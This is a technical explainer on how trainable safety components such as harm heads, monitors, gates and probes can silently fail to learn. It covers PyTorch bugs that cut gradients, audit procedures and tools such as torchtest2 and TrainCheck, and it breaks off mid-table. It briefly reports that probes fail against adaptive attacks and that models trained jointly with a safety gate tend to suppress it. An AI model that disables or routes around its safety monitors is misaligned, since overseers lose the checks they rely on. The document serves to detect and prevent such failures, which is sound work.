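# Detecting Safety Components That Silently Fail to Learn During Training

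## What safety components are and what it means for one to learn

A safety component is a trainable part of an AI system meant to detect, score, block or limit harmful behaviour. It usually reads or changes the internal activity of a much larger network, called the backbone. Engineers train it like the rest of the system, by adjusting its numbers step by step to reduce some measure of error. But a harm detector can go through an entire training run without triggering an error message, end up in the saved model, where people may rely on it, and be no better at separating harmful text from harmless text than it was at the start.

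### Four kinds of component

An auxiliary head is a small output layer that engineers add to a model's backbone and train on its own measure of error. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and normally uses the last layer's hidden state to predict the next token. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also feeds that hidden state to a small network that returns the probability that the text so far is unsafe. Training this network involves about 1.1 percent as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as retraining the full backbone. With Gemma2-9B as the backbone, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of harmful cases caught, averaged 79.3 on users' prompts and 84.3 on the model's responses. It missed 3 percent of the harmful prompts in one benchmark and 32 percent in another,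 where harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by about ten to one.

A monitor scores inputs, outputs or internal activity and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The monitor in *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG group, reads several layers of the model it monitors, called the backbone, as it generates text, and gives every token a risk score for each category of harm. On a backbone of about 122 billion parameters, the monitor slows the system by only 0.82 to 2.26 percent, so it can run on all traffic.

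A gate is a learned value that scales, routes or blocks a signal or an action. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for models that take both images and text. A linear head scores the final-layer state at every token. When the probability of unsafe output passes 0.8, the gate switches on a safety adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the backbone, from the next token onwards. The adapter stays on for eight tokens, and each new crossing of the threshold restarts the count. In the affected layers the weights are W + g·ΔW, where ΔW is the adapter's contribution and g is 0 or 1, so a closed gate (g = 0) leaves the backbone unchanged.

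A probe is a small classifier that engineers fit to the backbone's internal activity, usually without changing the backbone. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded the activity at one middle layer, and fitted classifiers to it. The simplest classifier multiplies each token's state by a vector of weights and averages the results over the prompt to get a score. A score above a threshold can trigger a countermeasure. The work informed Google's deployment of such probes in the public versions of Gemini.

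These terms describe what a component does more than how it is built, and one component can fit several of them. For example, a probe with a threshold and an alarm is also a monitor, and the detector in SafeRI is a head that drives a gate.

### How training changes a parameter

Each training step starts with the forward pass, in which the network takes a batch of examples and computes its outputs. A loss function compares those outputs with the right answers and returns one number, the loss, which is higher when the outputs are worse. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Finally, the optimizer moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

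PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a tutorial for a widely used training library, uses the toy loss Q = 3a³ − b². At a = 2 and b = 6, the gradient is 9a² = 36 for a and −2b = −12 for b, so a tiny increase in a raises the loss by about 36 times that increase, and a tiny increase in b lowers it by about 12 times that increase. With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.01, plain gradient descent would lower a by 0.01 × 36 = 0.36, to 1.64, and raise b by 0.01 × 12 = 0.12, to 6.12.

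To find these rates, the library records the operations that link the parameters to the loss in a training graph. The backward pass starts at the loss and works back along the graph, using the chain rule to multiply the rates of successive operations. A parameter with no path to the loss gets no gradient. The software doesn't treat this as an error because engineers often freeze parameters they want to keep. In PyTorch's example, the programmer freezes a whole image classifier, replaces its last layer with a new one, and passes every parameter to the optimizer. Only the new layer changes, and the program runs normally. If someone disconnects a harm head by accident, the program also runs normally, without updating the head.

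In a healthy training run, the loss falls. PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters* shows a small network learning to sort images into ten classes. The loss starts at 2.30, the value for uniform guessing over ten classes (ln 10). After ten passes through the data, the average loss on unseen images is 0.78, and the network sorts 70.3 percent of them correctly. The falling loss is decent evidence of learning here because the run has only one network and one loss.

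### Joint training and the frozen backbone

Many safety components share a run with the main task. The usual form of the loss is then

L = L_task + λ·L_safety

where L_task is the loss on the main job (for a language model, predicting the next token), L_safety is the component's own loss, and λ is a weight that the engineers choose. The backbone's parameters get a gradient from both terms. A harm head's parameters normally play no part in next-token prediction, so their gradient is λ times the gradient of L_safety and nothing else.

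The total loss changes little whether or not that second term improves. Suppose L_task falls from 2.50 to 2.00 over a run, λ is 0.1, and half the labelled texts are harmful. A head that gives every text a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. If it never learns, the total falls from 2.57 to 2.07, and if it learns perfectly, the total ends only 0.07 lower, at 2.00. The printed batch losses in the last pass of PyTorch's sample run range from 0.67 to 0.90. That is a different task, but a gap of 0.07 could easily disappear in noise of that size. The obvious first remedy is to plot L_safety on its own.

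Small values of λ are realistic. One experiment in *DART* (2026) added a toxicity penalty to a language model's ordinary loss in this form and tried several values of λ. Higher values reduced both toxicity and accuracy, and 0.1 gave the best balance. The penalty trained the model itself rather than a separate head, but a small weight is presumably preferable for the same reason whenever the two terms conflict in a shared backbone. The value of λ is also a poor measure of how strongly the second term affects training. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (Shitara and Ochiai, 2026), which is not about safety, compared three auxiliary losses at the same λ and found that their effective gradients differed by more than a factor of ten.

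The same problem can arise inside a single head. Xuan and colleagues used a loss that adds two terms for whole prompts and responses to λ times a term for individual tokens. With a Llama backbone, removing the token term lowered the average F1 from 78.1 to 76.7 on prompts and from 81.7 to 80.0 on responses. A bug that silently zeroed that term would have lowered the scores by about as much, and a team without the comparison would probably have thought 76.7 was a decent result on prompts.

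The alternative is to freeze the backbone and train only the component, as in *PGuard*, SafeRI and the Gemini probes. For a detector, L_safety is then the only loss, so the loss curve at least reflects the detector's own training. However, the detector can use only what the backbone's activity already contains, whereas joint training can change that activity to suit the detector.

Ma and colleagues trained the detector first, then froze it and trained the adapter, so that the adapter would not learn the trigger as a side effect. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) gives a stronger reason for this order. When a gate and its adapters train together, the model tends to suppress the gate, which avoids the loss that safety interventions cause.

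Freezing does not rule out silent failure. Ma and colleagues mask out all but selected positions when computing the detector's loss, and a mistake in the mask can remove the examples the detector needs to learn from. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about training runs that went wrong, has a chapter on a masking bug that silently breaks supervised fine-tuning.

### Four conditions for a working component

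Our running example is a language model with a small harm head. At each token, the head takes the last-layer state h and returns a score s = σ(w·h + b), where w is a vector of weights, b is a number called the bias, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. When s exceeds 0.8, a gate stops the reply and puts a refusal in its place. The head trains jointly with the language model, with λ = 0.1.

Real systems come close to this, including SafeRI with its gate and *SafeSwitch* (2025), in which a classifier on the model's internal states activates a separate refusal head when it predicts an unsafe response. A head can be tiny. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) fitted a head with 2,305 parameters to a frozen model with two billion. The head's score estimates whether an answer is correct, and a gate uses that score to decide which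 answers an agent may act on without human review.

The harm head does its job only if four things are true, and each of them can hold while the next one fails.

For the head to learn, the training graph must have a path from the loss to w and b, and the gradient along it must be nonzero. Only L_safety can supply that gradient. If the code leaves L_safety out of the total loss, w and b receive no gradient, while the language model trains as usual.

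For a component to learn, its parameters have to change. The optimizer updates only the parameters that the programmer has registered with it. If the programmer creates the optimizer before adding the head, the head can have correct gradients and still hold its starting values at the end of the run.

The score has to vary with the hazard, and a change in the head's parameters during training does not guarantee this. Suppose 1 percent of the training texts are harmful and the head learns only its bias, which settles near −4.6. The head then gives every text a score of 0.01, so it cannot tell harmful texts from harmless ones, even though its loss has fallen by more than 90 percent, from 0.69 to about 0.06.

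Alves and Vermeersch included a constant of this kind among their comparisons. It was perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched the observed frequencies, and its mean squared error was 0.16, the same as that of their trained head. The two differed in AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The trained head's AUC was about 0.88, while the constant's was 0.5 because a constant cannot rank cases.

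Ma and colleagues tested for variation more directly. They paired each prompt with two partial answers, one safe and one unsafe, so a detector could not score well just by reacting to alarming questions. At the threshold of 0.8, the detector caught 92.0 percent of the unsafe answers, and 88.5 percent of its alarms were right.

Finally, the score has to change what the system does. *PGuard* returns its scores as metadata alongside the reply and does not affect which words the model chooses. The application determines whether to report, interrupt or steer. If it only logs the scores, it will produce the same text whether or not the monitor works.

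The natural way to test a gate is to compare the system with and without it. On one backbone, SafeRI raised the average over five safety benchmarks from 86.56 to 88.88, while general ability barely changed (67.85 to 67.64). The gain is modest partly because the backbone already scored above 94 on three of the five without SafeRI. This condition is therefore harder to check on a model that is already safe, because even a working gate has little to change.

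### Components that degrade and components that attackers evade

A component that never learned is different from one that learned and later degraded, for instance after an update to the backbone beneath it. If an earlier saved version passed its tests, the component did learn. A low score today is not enough to tell the two cases apart, and may not even mean that anything has broken. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) reports an example, although the heads in it are not safety components. As training improved a model's outputs, the AUC of a head that judges feasibility fell from 0.80 to 0.51, about what an untrained head would score. Yet an exact checker used in its place showed the same decline, and the head still scored between 0.940 and 0.991 on matched sets of outputs that tested feasibility itself. The AUC fell because the mix of failures had changed. Once the model had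 mostly learned to produce feasible outputs, the remaining failures were largely of other kinds. A harm head on a model that has become safer could presumably show the same pattern.

Evasion differs from a failure to learn because the component works but an attacker gets round it. The best probes that Kramár and colleagues trained performed about as well as a classifier made by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, their methods did little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the defence. Probes trained only on short prompts also did poorly on long ones. A probe with these weaknesses still responds to ordinary harmful prompts, which an untrained probe would not. New probe designs helped with long prompts, and more varied training data helped with other changes in the input, but neither would help a head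 that no gradient reaches.

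## Components that no gradient reaches, and how to audit for them

A disconnected component is one that training cannot change. Either the training graph has no path from the loss to the component's parameters, or the path exists but the optimizer does not include those parameters.

### Five ways to disconnect a harm head

In PyTorch, a working training step for the harm head in the running example looks roughly like this:

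```python
model.head = nn.Linear(d, 1)            # w and b
opt = Adam(model.parameters())          # backbone and head

opt.zero_grad()
h = model.backbone(tokens)
score = model.head(h)
safety_loss = bce(score, harmful)       # bce applies σ
loss = task_loss + 0.1 * safety_loss
loss.backward()
opt.step()
```

Five small mistakes can each disconnect the head while the program runs without an error.

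Programmers detach a tensor (an array of numbers) when they want its values without its history in the training graph. One misplaced call is enough:

```python
score = model.head(h).detach()
```

The safety loss still has the right value at every step, but no gradient path connects it to `w` and `b`. If it were the only loss, PyTorch would raise an error because the backward pass would have no graph to follow. In joint training, the task loss still has a path to the backbone, so the backward pass runs normally. The position of the `detach()` call matters, because `model.head(h.detach())` is a legitimate and common line that lets the head learn while keeping its gradient out of the backbone.

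A layer can also exist without ever running. This happens when somebody adds a new head and forgets to change the line that computes the score:

```python
score = model.old_head(h)               # model.head never runs
```

The old head learns, so L_safety falls. The new head sits in the saved model, untrained, with the right name and the right shape.

Rebuilding the loss as a new tensor has the same effect as detaching it:

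```python
safety_loss = torch.tensor(safety_loss.item())
```

Here `.item()` turns the loss into an ordinary number, which people often do for logging. The new tensor has the same value but no record of how it was computed, so gradients can't flow back through it. The total loss is still numerically correct, so plotting it doesn't reveal the problem.

Freezing the backbone can catch the head as well, if the head is already attached when the loop runs:

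```python
model.head = nn.Linear(d, 1)
for p in model.parameters():
    p.requires_grad = False
```

The head can train if the two steps are reversed. In the order shown, PyTorch stops with an error at the backward pass if nothing else in the model is trainable. If something else is trainable, such as an adapter added after the loop, the run continues without training the head. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, reproduced a real case of this from the PyTorch forum. A user adapting an image classifier had frozen everything except the BatchNorm layers, which rescale activity between other layers, so the new head was frozen too. Loss and accuracy kept changing because the BatchNorm parameters could still train.

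Finally, the programmer may create the optimizer too early:

```python
opt = Adam(model.parameters())
model.head = nn.Linear(d, 1)
```

An optimizer holds references to the specific tensors it received when it was created. If a new head later replaces an older one of the same name, the optimizer still holds the old head's tensors and does not update the new ones. Comparing parameter names will not reveal the problem.

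This last bug can be hard to see in the loss. The gradient still passes through the head into the backbone, which the optimizer does update, so the backbone can adapt its hidden states to a random w and lower L_safety. Plotting L_safety on its own would expose the detached tensor and the rebuilt loss, since the head cannot improve, but the plot could look normal with a stale optimizer or an old head still in use.

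Sometimes the framework cuts off a gradient without any explicit instruction in the programmer's code. *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* (2026) describes a case in networks that apply the same layers several times in a loop. To save memory, the training code computed gradients only for the last few loops and ran the earlier ones without recording them. During those earlier loops, PyTorch's mixed-precision mode, which does much of the arithmetic in a shorter number format, made and cached low-precision copies of the shared weights. The later loops reused these copies, which had no link to the training graph, so the shared weights received almost no gradient, and the remaining gradient was 87 percent wrong. The researchers found the bug only after scoring an entire study, which they had to throw out.

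### The gradient-flow audit

The audit goes through the component parameter by parameter and takes one training step:

1. List every parameter that ought to train, by name, starting from the component itself. Stop if the list is empty.
2. Check that each one is marked as trainable and that the optimizer holds that very tensor. Compare the objects in memory, since names and shapes can match after a replacement.
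3. Save a snapshot of the parameters and the optimizer's state, and reset every stored gradient to "none".
4. Run one batch through the real training code, with one backward pass from the total loss.
5. Sort the parameters into those with no gradient, those whose gradient is zero in every entry, and those with a nonzero gradient.
6. Let the optimizer take one step, and compare each parameter with the snapshot.
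7. Restore the snapshot.

"No gradient" means the path from the loss to the parameter is cut or the layer never ran. An all-zero gradient means the path exists but provides no learning signal, which is normal at the first step for layers deliberately initialized to zero. If a parameter has a nonzero gradient but doesn't change, the fault is in the optimizer or its settings, or the update is so small that rounding cancels it.

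The list in the first step should be based on what a person intends to train. Automated tools usually check only the parameters that the code marks as trainable, so they can miss a head frozen by accident. The reset in step 3 is needed because some training loops clear gradients by filling them with zeros. Without the reset, a parameter that once had a gradient but has since lost its path would show zero instead of "none".

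Comparing parameters with the snapshot isn't enough by itself, because a parameter can change while learning nothing from the current loss. Many optimizers apply weight decay, which shrinks parameters a little at every step, and some implementations apply it even when the gradient is all zeros. Momentum, the optimizer's running average of past gradients, can also keep changing a parameter after its gradient drops to zero.

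A gradient audit has to use a batch that activates the component. In SafeRI, the adapter's contribution is g·ΔW, where g is the gate's value, so the gradient for ΔW is proportional to g and is exactly zero while the gate is closed. The batch therefore needs examples that open the gate, because an audit on harmless text alone would flag a working adapter.

Step 4 specifies the real training code because of bugs like the one in the looped networks. That bug existed only in mixed precision, so an audit in full precision would have missed it. A check for a missing or zero gradient could also have missed it, because the gradient was tiny but not zero. After the failed study, the researchers began comparing the gradient in training precision with the gradient in full precision, on the GPU, before every job.

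### Why a sum of softmax outputs hides the gradient

A backward pass has to start from a single number. If the audit has no loss to work with, because the team is still writing the model, the obvious substitute is the sum of all the outputs. This fails for any network that ends in a softmax, the function that turns raw scores z into probabilities:

oᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. The derivative of a constant is zero, so the gradient of this sum is zero for every parameter, and even a healthy network looks disconnected. For example, a head with two outputs, "harmful" and "harmless", might return 0.7 and 0.3. Any parameter change that raises the first by 0.01 lowers the second by 0.01, so the sum stays at 1.

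Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, avoids this by multiplying each output by a fixed random number before adding them up:

S = Σᵢ rᵢ·oᵢ, with each rᵢ drawn from a normal distribution

With r = (0.5, −1.2) and outputs p and 1 − p, S is 0.5p − 1.2(1 − p) = 1.7p − 1.2. Its gradient is 1.7 times the gradient of p, so it is nonzero whenever the gradient of p is. The contributions of the two outputs would cancel only if the two random numbers were equal, which has probability zero. More generally, if a small change in a parameter changes any output to first order, the gradient of S with respect to that parameter is nonzero with probability 1. A parameter that affects the output can still have zero gradient at a flat point, such as θ = 0 for the function θ².

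This substitute tests whether the outputs depend on the parameters, but not whether the training loss does. The test would miss a rebuilt loss or a total that leaves out L_safety, so an audit of a harm head should use the actual training loss once one exists.

### How many injected bugs the checks find

Gwardys built these ideas into torchtest2, a library that runs 18 checks on a model with a single batch and then restores the model's state. The checks include the steps of the audit above, plus tests that the output varies between inputs, that every input affects the output, and that the loss falls when the model trains repeatedly on one batch. The library reports near-certain bugs as failures and suspicious but possibly intended behaviour as warnings.

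To evaluate the library, Gwardys injected one known bug at a time into healthy models and counted how often each tool detected it. A detection counted only if the tool failed the bugged model and passed the healthy original. He tuned the library on 103 models, then ran it without further changes on 191 models from architecture families not used in tuning. The results for those 191 models cover 15 of the 17 kinds of bug, in 2,561 bugged versions. The models are general image, text and audio networks, mostly small and untrained, and none is a safety component.

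torchtest2 detected 78 percent of the bugs. A training monitor that watched 100 steps for symptoms such as vanishing gradients detected 48 percent, the original torchtest library from 2019 detected 40 percent, and trying to overfit a single batch detected 22 percent. The monitor was Gwardys's own version of two published tools, with thresholds he chose himself, so the originals might have done somewhat better or worse.

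For disconnected components the overall figure is misleading, because it includes bugs of quite different kinds. torchtest2 failed none of the models that wrongly kept dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) active after training, for instance, though it often gave a warning. These are the detection rates on the unseen models for the bugs closest to those above:

| Injected bug | torchtest2 | Training monitor | torchtest (2019) | Overfit one batch |
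|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer never called | 94% | 87% | 76% | 0% |
| Graph cut in mid-network | 94% | 87% | 76% | 1% |
| Optimizer lacks the last layer | 94% | 87% | 76% | 2% |
| Loss rebuilt as a new tensor | 94% | 87% | 76% | 96% |
| All 15 kinds | 78% | 48% | 40% | 22% |

Most of the missing 6 percent are models whose healthy version already failed another check. When each check is counted separately, torchtest2 reported a new failure in 97 to 100 percent of cases of these four bugs.

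The last column matters most for safety components. Overfitting one batch is probably the most common advice for debugging a network. It works well for detecting that the whole model is disconnected, as with a rebuilt loss, but it almost never detects a single disconnected part. The rest of the network fits the batch without that part, or around it, as a backbone can fit itself around a random harm head. In joint training, the total loss on the batch will therefore fall even when the harm head is disconnected. The test becomes more useful if the engineers freeze the backbone and overfit the safety loss alone.

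False alarms were fairly rare in the frozen version. On the unseen models, it failed 11 of 191 healthy ones (6 percent) and gave warnings on 35. The training monitor failed 24, and the old torchtest failed 45. The first version that Gwardys ran on real models had failed 21 of the 103 healthy models despite passing its own test suite, partly because it reported an exactly zero gradient as an optimizer failure.

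Gwardys examined all 14 healthy unseen models that failed on any of three random seeds. Five were false alarms, one was an artefact of shrinking the model for the test, and eight were true findings. Three of the false alarms came from translation models that skip layers at random during training. A skipped layer gets no gradient in that pass, so the library now repeats the check with other seeds. Several of the true findings were harmless, such as parameters that the model uses only for other kinds of input. Whether an unused parameter is a bug depends on what the model's designers intended. That intention is rarely in doubt for a harm head, so a "no gradient" result on one deserves more weight than the same result in these 14 models.

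The checks are also fast. The median run took about a second, and a 91-million-parameter language model took six. Models of 210 million parameters and up didn't fit in the memory of Gwardys's laptop GPU, so the study gives little evidence of how long the checks take on backbones as large as those safety components are usually attached to.

### Bugs outside the model

Injected bugs are easier to find than real ones, partly because the person who writes the tool also chooses the bugs. Gwardys therefore tested torchtest2 on two independent collections of bugs. The first contains 28 reproduced PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow, but 13 of them crash the program and 6 are more questions than bugs. Of the 9 silent bugs that remain, a tool that looks at a model and one batch could detect only 3, and torchtest2 flagged all 3. One was a model that rebuilt some of its parameters from a plain number,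 the same mistake as the rebuilt loss.

The other collection holds 18 silent errors published by Jiang and colleagues, and again such tests could detect only 3. Gwardys could reproduce two of those, and torchtest2 gave warnings on both. One was the forum user's frozen head, which torchtest2 flagged because the loss on one batch did not fall by 90 percent. The frozen head passed the simpler overfitting test, which requires a fall of only 10 percent. The other 15 errors included data lost in transfers between GPUs, compiler bugs, and data loaders that all used the same random seed, none of which an audit of the harm head would reveal.

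Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to detect such errors by monitoring the training run itself. It checks training invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout a run. One example, from Jiang and Huang's *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (2026), is that optimizer steps should update the parameters. Writing hundreds of these rules by hand would be impractical, so TrainCheck infers them from runs known to be good, such as the official examples that come with a library.

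TrainCheck first logs each call to the library and each change to the model and the optimizer during a good run. It then creates candidate rules by filling in a small set of templates with items from the log. Each rule requires two values to stay equal, one event to happen inside another, or certain calls to occur in a certain order. TrainCheck tests each rule against all the logs and looks for a condition that separates the cases where the rule held from those where it failed. If TrainCheck finds one, it applies the rule only under that condition. Otherwise, it discards the rule.

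The conditions allowed it to catch the error in BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that Hugging Face and its partners trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. A model of this size doesn't fit on one GPU, so the training code splits most layers across several. Small layers called LayerNorm stay whole, with a copy on each GPU, and the copies must remain identical. The optimizer had a bug in gradient clipping, which scales down gradients that are too large. For the unsplit layers, the optimizer clipped the gradient only on the first GPU of each group, so the copies received different updates and drifted apart.

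A bug in BLOOM's training went unnoticed for ten days while the loss looked normal. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes the optimizer as a last-minute piece of work and the training as "surprisingly smooth and without major problems". The damage appears when the copies of the weights are merged into one saved model. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model and found that merging raised the loss on test data by 2.74 percent after 2,000 steps and by 4.67 percent after 4,000.

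We can catch this by checking that certain weights are equal on every GPU. TrainCheck infers which weights from the log of a good run. Suppose the log contains a LayerNorm weight on GPU 0, its copy on GPU 1, and a weight from a split layer on GPU 1. The candidate rule "parameters are equal" holds for the two LayerNorm copies and fails when either copy is paired with the split layer's weight. TrainCheck lists what is true of the pair that passed: both weights are in GPU memory, neither belongs to a split layer, and they are on different GPUs. It drops the first condition because the failing pairs also meet it. The remaining rule is that weights of unsplit layers should be equal across GPUs.

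Without the condition, the rule failed 38 times for every time it held, so a method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck learned the rule from a run on two GPUs with a different optimizer. In a reproduction of the BLOOM bug, clipping first took effect in the second step, and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third.

Each copy of BLOOM's LayerNorm weights received a gradient and changed, so the audit above would have passed them all. A harm head is small enough that a framework would probably copy it to every GPU too, exposing it to the same kind of error.

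Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors. It caught 18, each within one training iteration of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size caught 2 between them, both in models that had stopped learning altogether. On healthy programs, fewer than 2 percent of TrainCheck's rules raised false alarms when it had learned from five or six good runs.

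It also found new bugs, including a case of the early optimizer from the list above that affected a whole model. A user had created the optimizer before wrapping the model for training on several GPUs. The wrapper repacked the parameters into new tensors, but the optimizer kept the old ones, so the model stopped learning. Rules from one small example program produced 100 alarms, and 52 were genuine. Of the genuine alarms, 33 showed that the optimizer's update function never ran. About half of the false alarms concerned missing calls to a function that this model doesn't use, so they were easy to dismiss.

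It is unclear how much of this carries over to safety components. None of the 20 errors involved one, although the frozen image-classifier head, which TrainCheck caught, is similar. TrainCheck can learn only rules that its example runs display, and detecting one of the 20 errors required rules about a feature that appeared in only 1 of 15 available tutorials. A team's own harm head is unlikely to appear in any tutorial, and a general rule that optimizer steps change parameters might still hold when the backbone trains but the head doesn't. The safest source of rules is probably an earlier run of the same system in which the head demonstrably learned.

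A team without a good earlier run may still have a simpler program to compare with. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs one step of training across several GPUs and compares its intermediate values with those of a trusted single-GPU version. Some difference is unavoidable, because splitting the arithmetic changes the rounding. To estimate how much difference to allow, *TTrace* runs the trusted version twice, the second time with inputs altered by about the size of a rounding error, and measures how much the results change. In the paper's examples, bugs caused differences around 100 times the size of a rounding error.

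TTrace found 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in widely used training code from Nvidia, including one in which a parameter update failed entirely. It found one of these bugs in 54 seconds, whereas waiting for the two loss curves to differ by 3 percent took 6 hours and 40 minutes. However, it can find only differences between the two versions. If both use the same model code and that code detaches the harm head's score, they will agree and TTrace will miss the bug.

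### Trained parts that are missing from the tested model

One of the two errors that TrainCheck missed was in the code that saves the model, which left some weights out of the saved file. TrainCheck couldn't detect this from the training steps because they were correct. A component can therefore pass every check during training and still be missing from the model that people test or deploy.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used at Amazon that checks these stages separately. Between September and October 2026, it found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, in three training frameworks and five language models. Before loading a saved model, the system fills every parameter with NaN ("not a number"), a value that spreads through any calculation that uses it. If the loader skips a parameter, the NaN remains and is easy to find. To check saving, the system trains for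 one step with a learning rate of zero, which should change nothing, and requires the exported weights to match the originals exactly. If it cannot complete a comparison, it records the result as inconclusive, never as a pass.

A check like the NaN fill would probably have helped a team that was training an adapter for Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight language model, in April 2026. Two probes supplied the training signal, one scoring answers for fabricated facts and the other for weak reasoning. The team saved ten checkpoints over 200 steps. When it later ran the probes on four of them, the scores were identical across all four, to the last bit.

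Even training with no meaningful effect on a probe would shift its scores slightly, so identical scores suggested that the adapter hadn't been applied. Every parameter name in the saved file contained an extra `.language_model.` that the loading code didn't account for, so the loader applied none of the saved parameters and gave no error or warning. About ten hours of evaluations labeled as the trained model had tested the original model instead.

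The team renamed the parameters and added a test. It runs the same input through the model with and without the adapter and measures the largest difference between the two outputs. That difference was 0.000 before the fix and 0.654 afterwards. The test now stops the evaluation if the difference is 0.01 or less.

The test is worth copying for any adapter or gate that changes the backbone's output, but a result of 0.000 can mean either that the adapter failed to load or that it loaded correctly and never trained. Adapters of this common type usually start out adding nothing to the backbone. Comparing the weights in the saved file with their starting values shows which happened.

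## Connected components whose gradient is exactly zero

A component can have an intact path to the loss and still never learn. If the gradient is exactly zero for every parameter that would have to change for it to learn, the optimizer leaves those parameters where they are, so the gradient is zero at the next step too. The parameters are then at a fixed point of training.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and outputs their product. The right answer is 1, and the loss is (ab − 1)². The gradient is 2(ab − 1)·b for a and 2(ab − 1)·a for b. If both parameters start at zero, both gradients are zero and the loss stays at 1, although a = b = 1 would bring it to zero. If a starts at 0 and b at 0.5, the gradient for a is −1, so a changes at the first step and b can change at the second.

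Using a different random batch at each step can't move the component's parameters, because their gradient is zero for each example separately. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) calls a set of parameter values invariant if plain gradient descent can never leave it, regardless of the batches, batch size or learning rate. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron whose incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero stays that way with most common activation functions.

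### Two zeros in a gated branch

The case most likely to affect a safety component is a branch that an engineer adds to a trained backbone. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, analyse a branch of this form:

h' = h + tanh(α)·W_out·C(h, Z)

Here h is the backbone's hidden state, Z is the extra information from the branch, and C is a small network that combines the two. W_out is a weight matrix, and α is a single learned number that acts as a gate. Tanh maps α to a value between −1 and 1, with tanh(0) = 0.

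Engineers usually want a new branch to add nothing at first, so that training starts from the unchanged backbone. Setting either α or W_out to 0 achieves this, and a cautious engineer might set both to 0.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h'. The chain rule gives three gradients:

- for W_out: tanh(α) · g·C(h, Z)ᵀ
- for any weight θ inside C: tanh(α) · gᵀ·W_out·(∂C/∂θ)
- for α: (1 − tanh²(α)) · gᵀ·W_out·C(h, Z)

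The gradient of every weight in the branch contains the factor tanh(α), so if α = 0, all of these gradients are zero, whatever the data. The gradient of α contains W_out·C(h, Z), which is what the branch would add if the gate were open, so it is zero if W_out = 0. If α and W_out both start at zero, neither receives a nonzero gradient, and both stay at zero.

Momentum doesn't help, because an average of past gradients that were all zero is zero. Weight decay in AdamW, the optimizer that Romanova and colleagues used, doesn't help either, because it only shrinks each parameter slightly at every step, and a parameter at zero stays at zero. Rounding errors can't make the gradient nonzero, since zero times any finite number is exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic.

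The weights inside C usually start at random values, so weight decay changes them. A check that looks only for changed parameters could therefore pass a branch that is permanently stuck.

Either zero alone is harmless. If α = 0 and W_out is random, the gradient of α is almost certainly nonzero, so α moves at the first step. From the second step, tanh(α) is nonzero and gradients reach the rest of the branch. If W_out = 0 and α = 1.5, the gate is open, so W_out gets a gradient and moves at the first step. The weights inside C start moving one step later, because their gradient has W_out as a factor.

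The same algebra applies to LoRA, the most common adapter. LoRA adds a product of two small matrices, B·A, to a frozen weight matrix W. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (Li, Luo et al., 2025) explains that the standard recipe starts one matrix at zero and the other at random values, and that starting both at zero would prevent gradient descent from training them.

A safety adapter could plausibly get stuck this way. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a safety component similar to SafeRI, except that its learned gate g can take any value from 0 to 1 and scales a LoRA adapter. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the component cut the attack success rate on one benchmark from 32.3 to 0.5 percent. Its gate is a sigmoid with its own loss on labelled prompts, so the gate has a learning signal even while the adapter adds nothing. Suppose another team copied the design but used a single learned number for g, started it at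 zero, and gave it no loss of its own. LoRA usually starts one of its two matrices at zero, so the product g·B·A would contain two zeros and the adapter would never train. Each starting value looks sensible by itself, and the two might well be set in different files.

It is also doubtful that starting both matrices at zero helps. Li and colleagues found that LoRA generally does at least as well when both start at suitable nonzero values, especially at low learning rates, although the model then differs slightly from the original at the start. Setting just one matrix to zero is enough to make the starting model match the original exactly.

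Starting both values very close to zero is safer than starting them at zero, but it doesn't guarantee that the component will learn. Chen and colleagues show that gradient noise can pull parameters towards an invariant set, even one where the loss is at a local maximum, and that the pull can be stronger when the ratio of learning rate to batch size is higher. Their theory covers plain gradient descent. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) gives conditions under which parameters also get trapped this way with Adam and AdamW, which train most large models. Neither work studies safety components, and it's unclear how often a small gate in a large backbone would meet those conditions.

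### A working path beside the stuck one

Romanova and colleagues measured the harm caused by the two zeros in a personalization component that had nothing to do with safety. The component was a branch that carried a user's history, made up of news articles from that user's profile, into a frozen language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to sort further articles into 15 categories. The history also reached the model by a parallel path, through eight learned vectors, called a prefix, placed in front of the input.

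They tried all four combinations of starting values, with three random seeds each. Every run had 600 training steps, and the test used 300 articles. The gradient and gate columns come from step 590 of one seed:

| Starting values | Accuracy | Branch gradient norm | Size of gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, W_out = 0 | 0.480 ± 0.178 | 0.0 | 0.000000 |
| α = 0, W_out random | 0.677 ± 0.033 | 2.1 | 0.006787 |
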